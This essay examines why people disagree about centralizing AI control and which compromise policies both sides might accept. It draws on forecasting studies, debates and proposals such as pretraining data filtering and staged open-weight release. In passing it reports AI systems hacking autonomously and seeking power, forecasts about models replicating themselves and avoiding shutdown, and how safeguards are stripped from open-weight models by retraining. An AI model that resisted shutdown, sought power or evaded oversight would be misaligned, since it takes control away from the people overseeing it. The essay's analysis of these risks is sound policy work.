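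People also differ in how far they trust long theoretical arguments. Buterin takes the possibility of extinction seriously but says people should be wary of speculative hypotheses with many steps. In *Galaxy brain resistance*, he proposes judging a style of argument by how hard it is to misuse to justify whatever someone already wanted. By that standard, the argument that one group must take control of AI to save everyone deserves suspicion, because an ambitious group would make it whether or not it was true.

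Someone with this outlook may discount AI takeover, which has never happened, more than tyranny, which has happened many times. If they ignored takeover completely, distribution would win in the original table by 6 to 7. But it would be a mistake to ignore a danger because it has no track record, since no new kind of danger has one. Buterin does take such dangers into account, and in 2024 he put the chance of a terrible outcome such as extinction at 8% or 9%.

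### Asking what would change someone's mind

One way to separate these sources of disagreement is to ask people what finding would change their position, then see whether they change it if that finding appears. Someone whose disagreement is mainly factual should be able to name one. If no finding would change their position, it probably rests on values, which doesn't make it unreasonable. If a company's position changes with its business but not with the evidence, self-interest is the more likely explanation.

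Buterin's estimate had been about 10% a year earlier. He said he lowered it mainly because progress had felt slower than many people expected and the public had become much more aware of AI's risks. By the same reasoning, the rapid progress METR measured in 2026 should raise his estimate again, unless something else has changed. If it didn't, the pace of progress may not have mattered to him as much as he thought.

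*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* also names a condition. It says a panopticon would certainly do more harm than good without new ways of "aligning and constraining state power." Bostrom suggests one, "structured transparency," in which several independent parties must approve any use of the system and each official sees only the information they need. If such a system worked for years without abuse, the paper's author should become more willing to accept it. Continued opposition would suggest that the author valued privacy in itself or doubted the evidence.

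People might oppose central control of AI because they oppose all drastic restrictions, or because it gives some people power that others lack. Buterin's objection seems to be mainly the second, since he has suggested a drastic restriction himself. In early 2025, Bitcoinist reported his idea of cutting the world's computing capacity by 90% to 99% for a year or two if an AI threat began to get out of control. The mechanism would make it impractical to let one device keep running without authorizing all the others.

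The test has an important limit, because values can influence what people believe. Someone who hates surveillance may look much harder for flaws in a study showing that it works than in one showing that it fails. Their disagreement will then look factual, but new studies won't do much to resolve it. Asking them to suppose surveillance works and nobody will abuse it can reveal whether they would still object.

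If someone doesn't change sides after a new finding, that doesn't prove bad faith either. The finding may be weak, or the effect may be too small to change their position given their values, as it was for the person who counted tyranny as 0.4 times as bad. Bad faith is easier to recognize if people say beforehand how large an effect would change their minds and who will judge the result, because they have less room to reinterpret it afterward.

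## What have structured attempts to find the cruxes achieved?

Several groups have asked people who disagree about AI to work out together what would change their minds. Participants often came to understand each other's arguments, and some found unexpected agreement, but few changed their main position. The most careful of these studies measured disagreement about how dangerous AI is. Nobody seems to have run a comparable study on who should control AI.

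### Three ways to structure an argument

Double crux, the technique in Sabien's handbook chapter, needs only two people, who look for a belief that would change both their minds. Usually nobody checks afterward whether either person changed their mind.

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, describe a more formal method, adversarial collaboration, in which researchers with clashing theories design studies together to test their competing predictions. A neutral umpire often makes each side describe the other's view fairly. The two sides agree in advance which results should move each of them toward the other's view, which makes it harder to explain a result away later.

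Even in ordinary science, this seldom converts anyone. When Isch and colleagues asked scholars who had tried it whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group said each theory had changed a little, or that they now knew when each side's intuition held.

Facilitated meetings bring a larger group together to write a document they can all sign. They are good at finding agreement, but the easiest way to get everyone to sign is to leave out the points they still dispute.

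### The Forecasting Research Institute's study

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked specialists and "superforecasters" about threats to humanity. Superforecasters are generalists with an exceptional record of predicting events, mostly a year or two ahead. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

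Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk, so the institute ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, presented the full results in March 2024. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

The study had 22 participants. Eleven were "skeptics" from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other 11 were "concerned" specialists, whom the institute expected to put the chance above 10%. The institute found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the study.

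Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on a private forum and held about 35 moderated one-hour video calls, in which each person had to summarize the other's views. Together with the researchers, they came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which were questions that would have an answer by 2030. The researchers turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of another four.

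Everyone also forecast whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the human population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Median forecast of catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The discussions contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of these three dropped from 60% to 30%.

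Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap well either. In a survey, each group summarized the other's best arguments much as the other group described its own, although a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics had left out the concerned group's first point, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The survey was done only at the end of the project, so it's unclear how much of this understanding the project produced.

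### How the study measured a crux

Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to know how much each question mattered, so they used two measures. Value of information is how much a person expects the answer to change their own forecast. If U is the catastrophe and C is the possible crux, the formula is:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

D is the distance between a new forecast p and an old forecast q:

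D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is zero when the forecast stays the same and grows the further the forecast moves. The formula weights each possible move by how likely the person thinks it is, so a shocking event they consider very unlikely gets a low score.

In the report's example, Alice sees a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. Her forecast of catastrophe will rise to 28% if AI does this and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. With base-10 logarithms, the question of whether AI will do this scores 0.0045, while a question that told her for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.217. The answer would therefore settle only about 2% of Alice's uncertainty, which is about as good as the questions that ranked highest for the concerned group.

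Value of discrimination measures how much closer the answer to a question would bring two people's views. The best question by this measure was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a controlled environment. The table shows the forecasts of two participants, whom the report calls Blake and Yael.

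| | Blake, a skeptic | Yael, concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.2% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If nobody finds them by 2030 | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake put the chance of such a finding at 15% and Yael at 31.5%, which the researchers combined into about 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point less than the current gap. On the study's logarithmic scale, the reduction is 5.35%. By either measure, the best question anyone found would close only about a twentieth of the disagreement on average.

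If METR found the dangerous abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more than before, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. They would move closer only if METR had found no such abilities by 2030 and Yael became a little less worried.

Sabien's method depends on finding a belief that matters to both people, but the study suggests that strong examples are rare in this debate. The skeptics' five most informative questions did not overlap with the concerned group's five. Both groups cared most about whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the skeptics, that meant superforecasters becoming more worried, and for the concerned group, it meant five respected alignment researchers becoming less worried.

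### What it says about centralization

The study was about the size of AI risk, so it can't show whether central control would raise or lower that risk. But a few of its questions touched on control, and the table compares them with two others.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned / skeptics | Concerned group's risk if yes / no | Skeptics' risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% / 3% | 9% / 21.8% | 0.09% / 0.10% |
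| International AI safety body including the US and China | 25% / 15% | 17% / 22.2% | 0.10% / 0.12% |
| US law requires testing before deployment | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

All the figures are medians, and the median person may differ from one column to the next. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants were describing the kind of world in which a pause would happen, which might be one where governments were already unusually careful. So the first row may not mean that the concerned group thinks a pause would itself cut the risk by more than half.

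The study's definition of catastrophe is a bigger problem for this debate. The definition excludes a dictator using AI to rule eight billion people forever, because the population and the economy would both stay far above the thresholds. It also excludes a pandemic virus that kills half of humanity. The study therefore left out the disaster that many supporters of decentralization fear most, along with most of the misuse that worries their opponents.

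The two groups were closer on a broader set of bad outcomes. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics a 30% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. They disagreed mostly about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

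That difference could matter for centralization, because someone who expects four more centuries of human control has little reason to accept emergency powers now. But people with low forecasts don't always favor weaker policies. One skeptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same response as a 25% chance, since both were far too high.

### Which of the questions have answers

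One of the 2030 questions appears to have been settled already. The question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). To resolve the question, a panel must agree that the key pieces came from prompting an AI system, which should not be difficult here.

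Both groups had thought this unlikely, though the skeptics came closer, giving it a 20% chance to the concerned group's 10%. Neither expected it to matter much. Their 2023 forecasts imply that it should bring the two groups only slightly closer together, even though it is one of the most famous results in the history of mathematics.

The question about METR still seems open. The Hugging Face attack was alarming, but a yes requires a conclusion that models can plan their own replication, gather resources and avoid being switched off. Judges might disagree about what that means. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post asked whether a model would qualify if its remaining copies could restart the ones somebody turned off, or whether it would have to break into secure computing clusters, which is much harder.

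Another question was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy one of its own expensive systems after the system sought power, such as by hacking autonomously. The 2026 incidents meet the hacking condition, but OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra probably doesn't count as trying to disable or destroy it, since holding back a product doesn't disable it.

Such forecasts can quickly become outdated. In the earlier tournament, specialists expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in 2025.

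### Two opposed schools look for common ground

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) brought together two groups whose best-known works conflict. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen wrote *AI 2027*, the scenario that Buterin criticized. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote "AI as Normal Technology," which argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

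At a two-day workshop in July 2025, Kapoor, Larsen and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini looked for near-term questions on which the two schools strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then drafted a list of points of agreement, which the others rewrote until they were satisfied. The magazine Asterisk published the resulting essay that November.

The list of points on which both schools agree has 11 items. Both accept that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI," meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within a decade. They expect AI to do extremely well on most existing tests within a few years but still sometimes fail at simple jobs like booking a flight. They agree that alignment is unsolved, that current AI shouldn't control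 critical systems, and that a secret burst of AI improving AI would be dangerous. They also support several policies, mostly on transparency and government expertise.

They still disagree mostly about the longer term. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033. Kapoor and Narayanan think it will take a long process of learning from the real world, which can't be rushed inside a laboratory, and they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The two schools also disagree about how well a high test score predicts useful work, and about whether other controls could contain a very capable, misaligned AI.

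Both sides had warned that this gap would be hard to close. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, called the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic" because the group expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years. Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, said that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another.

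People can also agree on a forecast and all be wrong. The essay predicts that in early 2029 AI will still be unable to discover new science independently. That prediction looks doubtful after the Riemann proof, even though Alpöge guided Claude part of the way.

None of the 11 agreements covers how many companies should build frontier AI or whether anyone should publish a model's weights, and the two schools seem to differ on this. "AI as Normal Technology" preferred making society more resilient to trying to keep AI out of most people's hands, while Kokotajlo doubts that resilience would be enough against a superintelligence. The near-term agreement is still useful to know about, because it means evidence from the next two or three years may not show which school is right. The authors said they were working on measures that could tell the two futures apart sooner.

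### The meetings on openness and safety

Just before the British government's AI Safety Summit in late 2023, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, coordinated an open letter with Columbia University. According to Columbia's Institute of Global Politics, more than 1,800 experts and community members stated in it that in AI safety "openness is an antidote not a poison." The letter showed that many people rejected the idea that safety requires secrecy. But people who disagreed could simply not sign, so the letter didn't show what divided them from the signatories.

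The meetings that followed were more constructive. Mozilla's *Policy Readout* describes the first Columbia Convening, on February 29, 2024, where over 40 people from AI start-ups, larger companies, nonprofit labs and civil society discussed what "open" should mean. Their framework treats openness as a matter of degree and considers each part of an AI system separately. Separating the parts removes one source of confusion, since someone who opposes publishing a model's weights might not object to publishing its test results.

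The second convening took place in San Francisco on November 19, 2024, with over 45 participants. Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* explains that twelve of them had prepared for six weeks. François (2025) reports that the working groups produced a research agenda on safety and open-source AI, and a map of the tools developers already have, and those they still need, to deploy open models safely.

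The participants agreed on a good deal of technical work, but they had come to promote approaches to safety that "embody the values of openness." Anyone who thinks no developer should publish a model that could help make a pandemic virus would have found the main question already decided. The research could still shift the debate, because a safeguard that people couldn't remove from downloaded weights would greatly weaken one of the strongest objections to open models.

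### Buterin and Verdon

In April 2026, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz posted a debate between Vitalik Buterin and Guillaume Verdon, moderated by Eddy Lazzarin of the firm's crypto team. Verdon runs the computing company Extropic and is a founder of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin named his own approach d/acc partly in reply to it. The firm's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) lists the topics as whether anyone can or should steer AI progress, how dangerous concentrated power is, and how open source and decentralization affect who gains from more powerful AI.

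Buterin and Verdon had both long opposed putting AI under the control of a few institutions, so the debate was mainly between two kinds of decentralizer. They differ over speed. Buterin wants to favor defensive technologies and has proposed ways to slow AI down in an emergency, while Verdon thinks attempts to slow it lead to concentrated power. Their disagreement is useful because it separates wanting power widely spread from opposing a slowdown, two views that people often conflate.

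The debate was a podcast rather than an experiment, and a16z's announcement doesn't mention either man changing his mind. A moderator could learn more from a debate like this by asking both speakers, beforehand and again at the end, what would make them accept a binding limit on AI.

### Why minds changed so little

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. A consistent person's forecast today is the average of the forecasts they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. A skeptic at 0.1% therefore can't expect more than a 10% chance of rising to 1%, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%. People with extreme forecasts have to think that almost every question is unlikely to change their forecast much.

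The questions that matter most also resolve late. A forecast about 2100 depends on decades of events, and a question that resolves by 2030 can capture only the earliest of them. The skeptics worried mostly about later centuries, which no near-term question could cover.

People also aren't very good at predicting what will change their minds. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, but several lowered those forecasts during the study because policymakers had started to pay attention. Wording affected the answers too. The study asked about the same two escalating AI-caused disasters in a ten-minute question and an hour-long one. The median concerned participant's answer to one implied a 37% chance of catastrophe if the disasters happened, and the median for the other implied 17%. With only 11 people in each group, many of the rankings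 could easily have come out differently by chance.

Readers also argued about the concerned group's reliance on long theoretical arguments. One commenter on the institute's summary suggested that anyone predicting a break with history has to offer a theory with several steps, while a skeptic can just point to the historical record. Another replied that this probably explained the reliance, but that the lack of movement in people's views still counted heavily against the concerned group. Long arguments about the future usually fail, and this commenter reasoned that one that can't persuade smart people with good forecasting records probably isn't strong enough to be an exception. Both have a point, but superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that mostly resolved within two years, and nobody knows how well that skill carries over to forecasts about 2100.

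How participants were selected affects the results of all these exercises. The Forecasting Research Institute chose people because they disagreed, whereas the signatories of Mozilla's letter already shared its position. At a Harvard event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 89 attendees completed surveys before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median estimate afterward was 70% for extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continued unimpeded. The estimate may be high partly because this outcome is broader than the institute's, and partly because the attendees had chosen to come to an event about that book.

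### Asking about centralization directly

A study of centralization would have to compare policies. Participants could estimate the chance of several disasters by 2040, such as an attack that kills a million people, an AI takeover, and an illegal seizure of power that lasts more than ten years. They would make each estimate twice, once assuming that the United States merges its frontier projects in 2028 and once assuming that it doesn't. To isolate the effect of the merger, the researchers could ask participants to imagine that a coin toss decides it. Otherwise participants may picture a merger only in a world already at war or in a panic, as those in the 2023 study seem to have done with the pause.

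Participants should also say how bad each disaster would be compared with the others. Without that, the researchers couldn't tell a disagreement about facts from one about values.

The best crux for such a study might score low on the institute's measures. Suppose two people are deciding whether governments should restrict open weights, and a large laboratory trial is about to test how much open models help beginners make a virus. The numbers in this example are invented.

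| Estimated chance of disaster | Supporter of restriction | Supporter of open release |
|---|---|---|
| With restriction | 12% | 12% |
| With open release, as things stand | 14% | 10% |
| With open release, if the trial finds a large effect | 20% | 14% |
| With open release, if it finds little effect | 11.4% | 9% |

The supporter of restriction thinks there is a 30% chance of a large effect, and the supporter of open release thinks 20%. Both will prefer restriction if the trial finds a large effect and open release if it doesn't. Their estimates will still differ, and finding a large effect will widen the gap from four points to six, but they will agree on what to do. A study of centralization should look for questions like this, which can change which policy someone prefers even if they barely change how worried that person is.

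Good candidates would resolve within two or three years and would include some that could embarrass each side:

- Will an open-weight model stay within six months of the frontier through 2028?
- Will a randomized trial find that an open model at least doubles beginners' success at making a harmless virus?
- Will outside inspectors discover a hidden loyalty in a model that a government or company has deployed?
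- Will a government defy a court order that limits its control over an AI company?
- Will AI-assisted defenders fix most critical software flaws before anyone exploits them?

The participants would need to include people who publish open models, people who favor a single national project and people who would halt frontier development altogether. It would also help to include forecasters with no stake in the argument and people from countries that wouldn't host any of the projects. If one funder recommended everybody on one side, the results would partly reflect that funder's circle.

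A single probability may also hide how much a person doesn't know. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, illustrates this with a six-sided die that has a star on one side and might have one on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, and two people who know the same things about the die could give those two different answers. CSET suggests reporting both figures when ignorance matters more than randomness. Similarly, two people who put the chance that a merged AI project would end in tyranny at 2% and 20% might find that they both accept the whole range and differ only on which end a government should plan for.

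## Which positions could both sides accept?

People who disagree about how likely a disaster is can still support the same policy if it makes sense under either estimate. Seven proposals come fairly close to this. Public spending on defenses requires the smallest concession from each side, and open models trained without material on dangerous biology look promising. Agreement is hardest on what should happen when an open model fails a safety test, because somebody must have the power to stop its release.

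### The same tests for open and closed models

Amodei's July statement asked for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic (2026) had published a detailed plan in June, called the Advanced AI Framework. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Universities and most start-ups would be exempt. The rest would have to:

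- test their models for help with biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three;
- publish the results, along with a report on overall risk at least every six months;
- give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models, and let the evaluator publish a review;
- report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days.

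Anthropic says an agency could enforce this by fining a developer, stopping it from releasing more models until it fixed a violation, or, in extreme cases, restricting models already in use. To prevent abuse, the agency might have to ask a court for each penalty and hold equally capable models to the same standards. In an emergency it could act first, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Under that rule, the government would have had to defend its June order against Fable 5 before a judge.

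In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the plan to how regulators test airplanes. He would limit the power to block a model to cases involving the four listed dangers.

Supporters of centralization would have to let several companies keep building models and publish those that pass evaluation. Supporters of decentralization would have to accept that an authority can stop a release. The two sides needn't agree on whether openness generally helps attackers, because evaluators would judge each model separately.

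The computing threshold may already be out of date. By Epoch AI's estimates, it would cover GPT-5 but not Kimi K2.5, which scored about as well with far less training computation. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. That would be fairer, but a developer would have to run tests to learn whether the rules applied to it.

The reporting rule is also narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to report the Medicare breach.

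Open and closed models may fare differently under the same standard. Anthropic's framework doesn't mention open weights, but it would have evaluators judge the danger that remains after a developer's safeguards. A closed model might pass because its developer monitors users and blocks dangerous requests, while an equally capable open model might fail because anyone can remove its safeguards. Casper found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had modified to remove safeguards. CTC Sentinel (2026) described an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on modified open models in a Tech Against Terrorism benchmark. A fair regulator could therefore reject many more open models than closed ones.

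A useful test of an open model has to include attempts to make it dangerous. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI ran such a test in 2025 before publishing its gpt-oss models. OpenAI retrained the model to perform malicious tasks and concluded that the result wasn't substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

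Tests also achieve little if nobody can act on the results. The British and American government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped with hacking without refusing. The institutes published their preliminary findings on July 23, 2026, but had no authority over Moonshot, the model's Chinese developer, which released the weights four days later, according to Forkast.

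### Delayed release, with defenders first

A developer could first give a new model to vetted defenders, then sell access more widely, and finally publish the weights on a date it had announced in advance. The delay would give defenders time to fix weaknesses the model could exploit. Announcing the date addresses the worry that a company will promise to open a model later and never do it.

Moonshot has voluntarily adopted part of this idea. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability." The company also described its October model as weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

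Other versions would release a model only to selected people or only in part. Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers might eventually share the weights of some high-risk models only with verified users for approved purposes, much as some medical databases restrict access. Casper describes a split release, in which the developer publishes most of a model but keeps some layers on a private server. Users could study and adapt much of the model but couldn't run all of it without the developer. Researchers still have to make split releases secure and efficient.

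Both sides can accept delaying a model's open release to give defenders a head start. Supporters of openness would have to wait, and supporters of restriction would have to accept that the model won't stay closed forever. They can agree to this even if they disagree about who benefits from access in the long run, because the head start helps defenders either way.

Three months would just have covered the ten weeks that PHP's developers took to fix their two critical flaws in 2026. It would do little to protect servers that nobody updates, and much less to protect people who need a new vaccine. Moonshot's rule also sets no upper limit on a model's capabilities. If closed labs sell a model that can help design a virus, an open developer could follow the rule and publish an equivalent a few months later.

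If AI were advancing very fast, a model released after even a three-month delay might be too weak to give anyone much power against the leading developer. Delaying release also doesn't protect against a misaligned system that its developer is already using internally.

### Open models without the dangerous knowledge

Most safeguards teach a finished model to refuse certain requests. Someone with the weights can usually undo this with a few hundred steps of retraining or fewer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous material.

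The researchers began with a list of words common in research relevant to biological weapons, such as "pathogen." Their strictest filter discarded every training document containing at least two of the words, which removed about 8% of the main collection. A looser version used a small AI model to review some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

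O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and tested them on biology questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. On the version of the test that didn't show the possible answers together, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

Next, the researchers attacked the models by retraining them on the missing biology. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of retraining, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards. Even retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of the earlier methods but had no effect on the filtered models.

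The attack's 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, which isn't much in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues think a real attacker would find it harder to collect good training material. Creating the harmless set they used, along with its test questions and related sets on other subjects, cost more than $200,000.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. In tests, filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, which scrambles how a model processes dangerous topics, prevented this, but no combination tested withstood both retraining and supplied passages. The weakness matters less for information that anyone can look up, since an attacker could find it without the model. A vaccine laboratory could even benefit from it by downloading a filtered model and supplying its own papers.

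Later work is mostly encouraging, though it used small models. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medical knowledge as its stand-in and actively suppressed it during training. At one billion parameters, undoing this took over 20 times as much retraining as undoing filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, where filtering worked better on larger ones. Specialized biology models may be less secure. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that attackers may be able to restore these models' harmful abilities despite filtering.

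Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot's work on its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, shows the effect of removing data at that size, though for hacking rather than biology. The company found that later training had been increasing K3's hacking ability as a side effect, partly through security material mixed in with general data and partly through practice tasks. It removed both from the open version and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

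Moonshot then gave the models recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel and allowed them up to three attempts to turn each flaw into a working attack. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
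| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it canceled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and anyone can now download a model that solves four out of five of these tasks. Removing the data looks more worthwhile when the model is compared with DeepSeek's, which is slightly better at hacking than the released version but worse than the unfiltered one would have been. The release therefore probably added less to what attackers could already do.

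Two reasons likely explain why filtering did less for Kimi than for the small biology models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with more training, so K3.1 Pro presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security. Hacking is also hard to separate from useful skills, since a programmer who can repair a flaw often understands how to exploit it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether filtering can work for such closely connected abilities.

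If both sides agreed to filtering training data, developers of open models would give up some useful knowledge, and their critics would accept the publication of otherwise very capable models. Developers can filter their own data, so nobody has to trust a regulator, but a careless or hostile developer can skip the filtering. Filtering also targets knowledge rather than behavior, so it would do little about misalignment.

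### Defensive acceleration and public resilience

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) gives a political reason for investing in defense. He argues that decentralized and democratic societies do best when defense is easy, and that people tend to end up ruled by the strongest when it is hard. If a city can stop an outbreak with clean air and quick tests, its residents have less reason to accept constant surveillance for protection.

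Anthropic reaches similar policies from the other side of the debate. The second half of its framework calls for stockpiles of reusable respirators, cleaner air in hospitals and schools, monitoring that can detect unfamiliar pathogens, and medicines that work against many viruses. Most of these would also help in a natural pandemic, so they would be worth having even if no terrorist ever got help from AI.

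Anthropic wants governments to pay for repairs to neglected software and send engineers to water utilities, small hospitals and school districts. It also wants public agencies funded to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as now, each within seven days, and large numbers of vetted defenders to get AI tools.

The program's main cost is money, and people can support it whether they think access favors attackers or defenders. They may still disagree about parts of it. Anthropic would require companies that make DNA to screen orders and verify customers, and would set binding deadlines for operators of critical infrastructure to install fixes. It also wants a government intelligence unit that combines AI companies' records of misuse with official reports. The unit would give the state more information about how people use AI, which conflicts with Buterin's aim of improving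 defense without strengthening a central authority, so someone could reasonably support the respirators but oppose the unit.

Defenses take years to build, so a very fast takeoff could happen before they are ready. They also work less well against some dangers. Respirators don't protect people from a government with an army of robots, and Anthropic concedes that plans for withstanding a loss of control are less mature than those for biology and hacking. Governments may also lose interest between emergencies, so Anthropic proposes requiring a public review after every major biological incident, with legal deadlines for fixing what went wrong.

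Even if both sides agreed on all of this, they would still disagree about which models to publish. But as defenses improve, a wrong decision about publishing a model would do less harm.

### Several developers, one safety floor

Governments could require every frontier developer to meet the same minimum standards while preventing any developer, or the government itself, from gaining control over the others. These standards could include testing, protecting model weights from theft, and reporting on models that companies use internally.

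Amodei worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He proposes that courts and legislatures oversee autonomous weapons alongside commanders, perhaps with judges able to switch them off, and that governments never use fully autonomous weapons against their own people. He thinks anyone facing legal action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. He also wants AI companies to divide power internally more than most businesses do.

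Supporters of centralization would give up the single project, and supporters of decentralization would accept common rules and inspections. Both sides could accept this compromise without agreeing on whether governments or companies are more dangerous, because it restrains both. It also leaves open whether anyone should publish model weights.

Whether both sides could accept the safety floor depends more on beliefs about misalignment. If one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the floor would have to make each project much safer than a single project would be. The floor might also lead all developers to rely on the same safety methods, which could then fail together.

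The floor would also take a larger share of revenue from smaller companies. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a company earning $500 million would spend 10% of its revenue on it, while one earning $50 billion would spend 0.1%. Public money for evaluators could help smaller developers survive. In a very fast takeoff, though, the leader might pull so far ahead that its legal competitors no longer restrained it.

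### Agreements that wait for a warning sign

People who disagree about whether something will happen can still agree in advance on what to do if it does. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed this approach after employees of AI companies asked for ways to pace AI development. Experts would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to safer work, such as serving customers, developing new applications, or doing safety and defense research.

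IFP suggests that thresholds might allow a compromise, since some people oppose pacing mainly because they don't expect AI to speed up so much. Suppose an agreement would take effect only if AI crossed a threshold, and would then cost $100 billion. Someone who sees a 5% chance of that expects it to cost $5 billion, while someone who sees a 60% chance expects $60 billion but thinks the danger would justify it. Skeptics should therefore be more willing to sign the more confident they are that AI will never cross the threshold.

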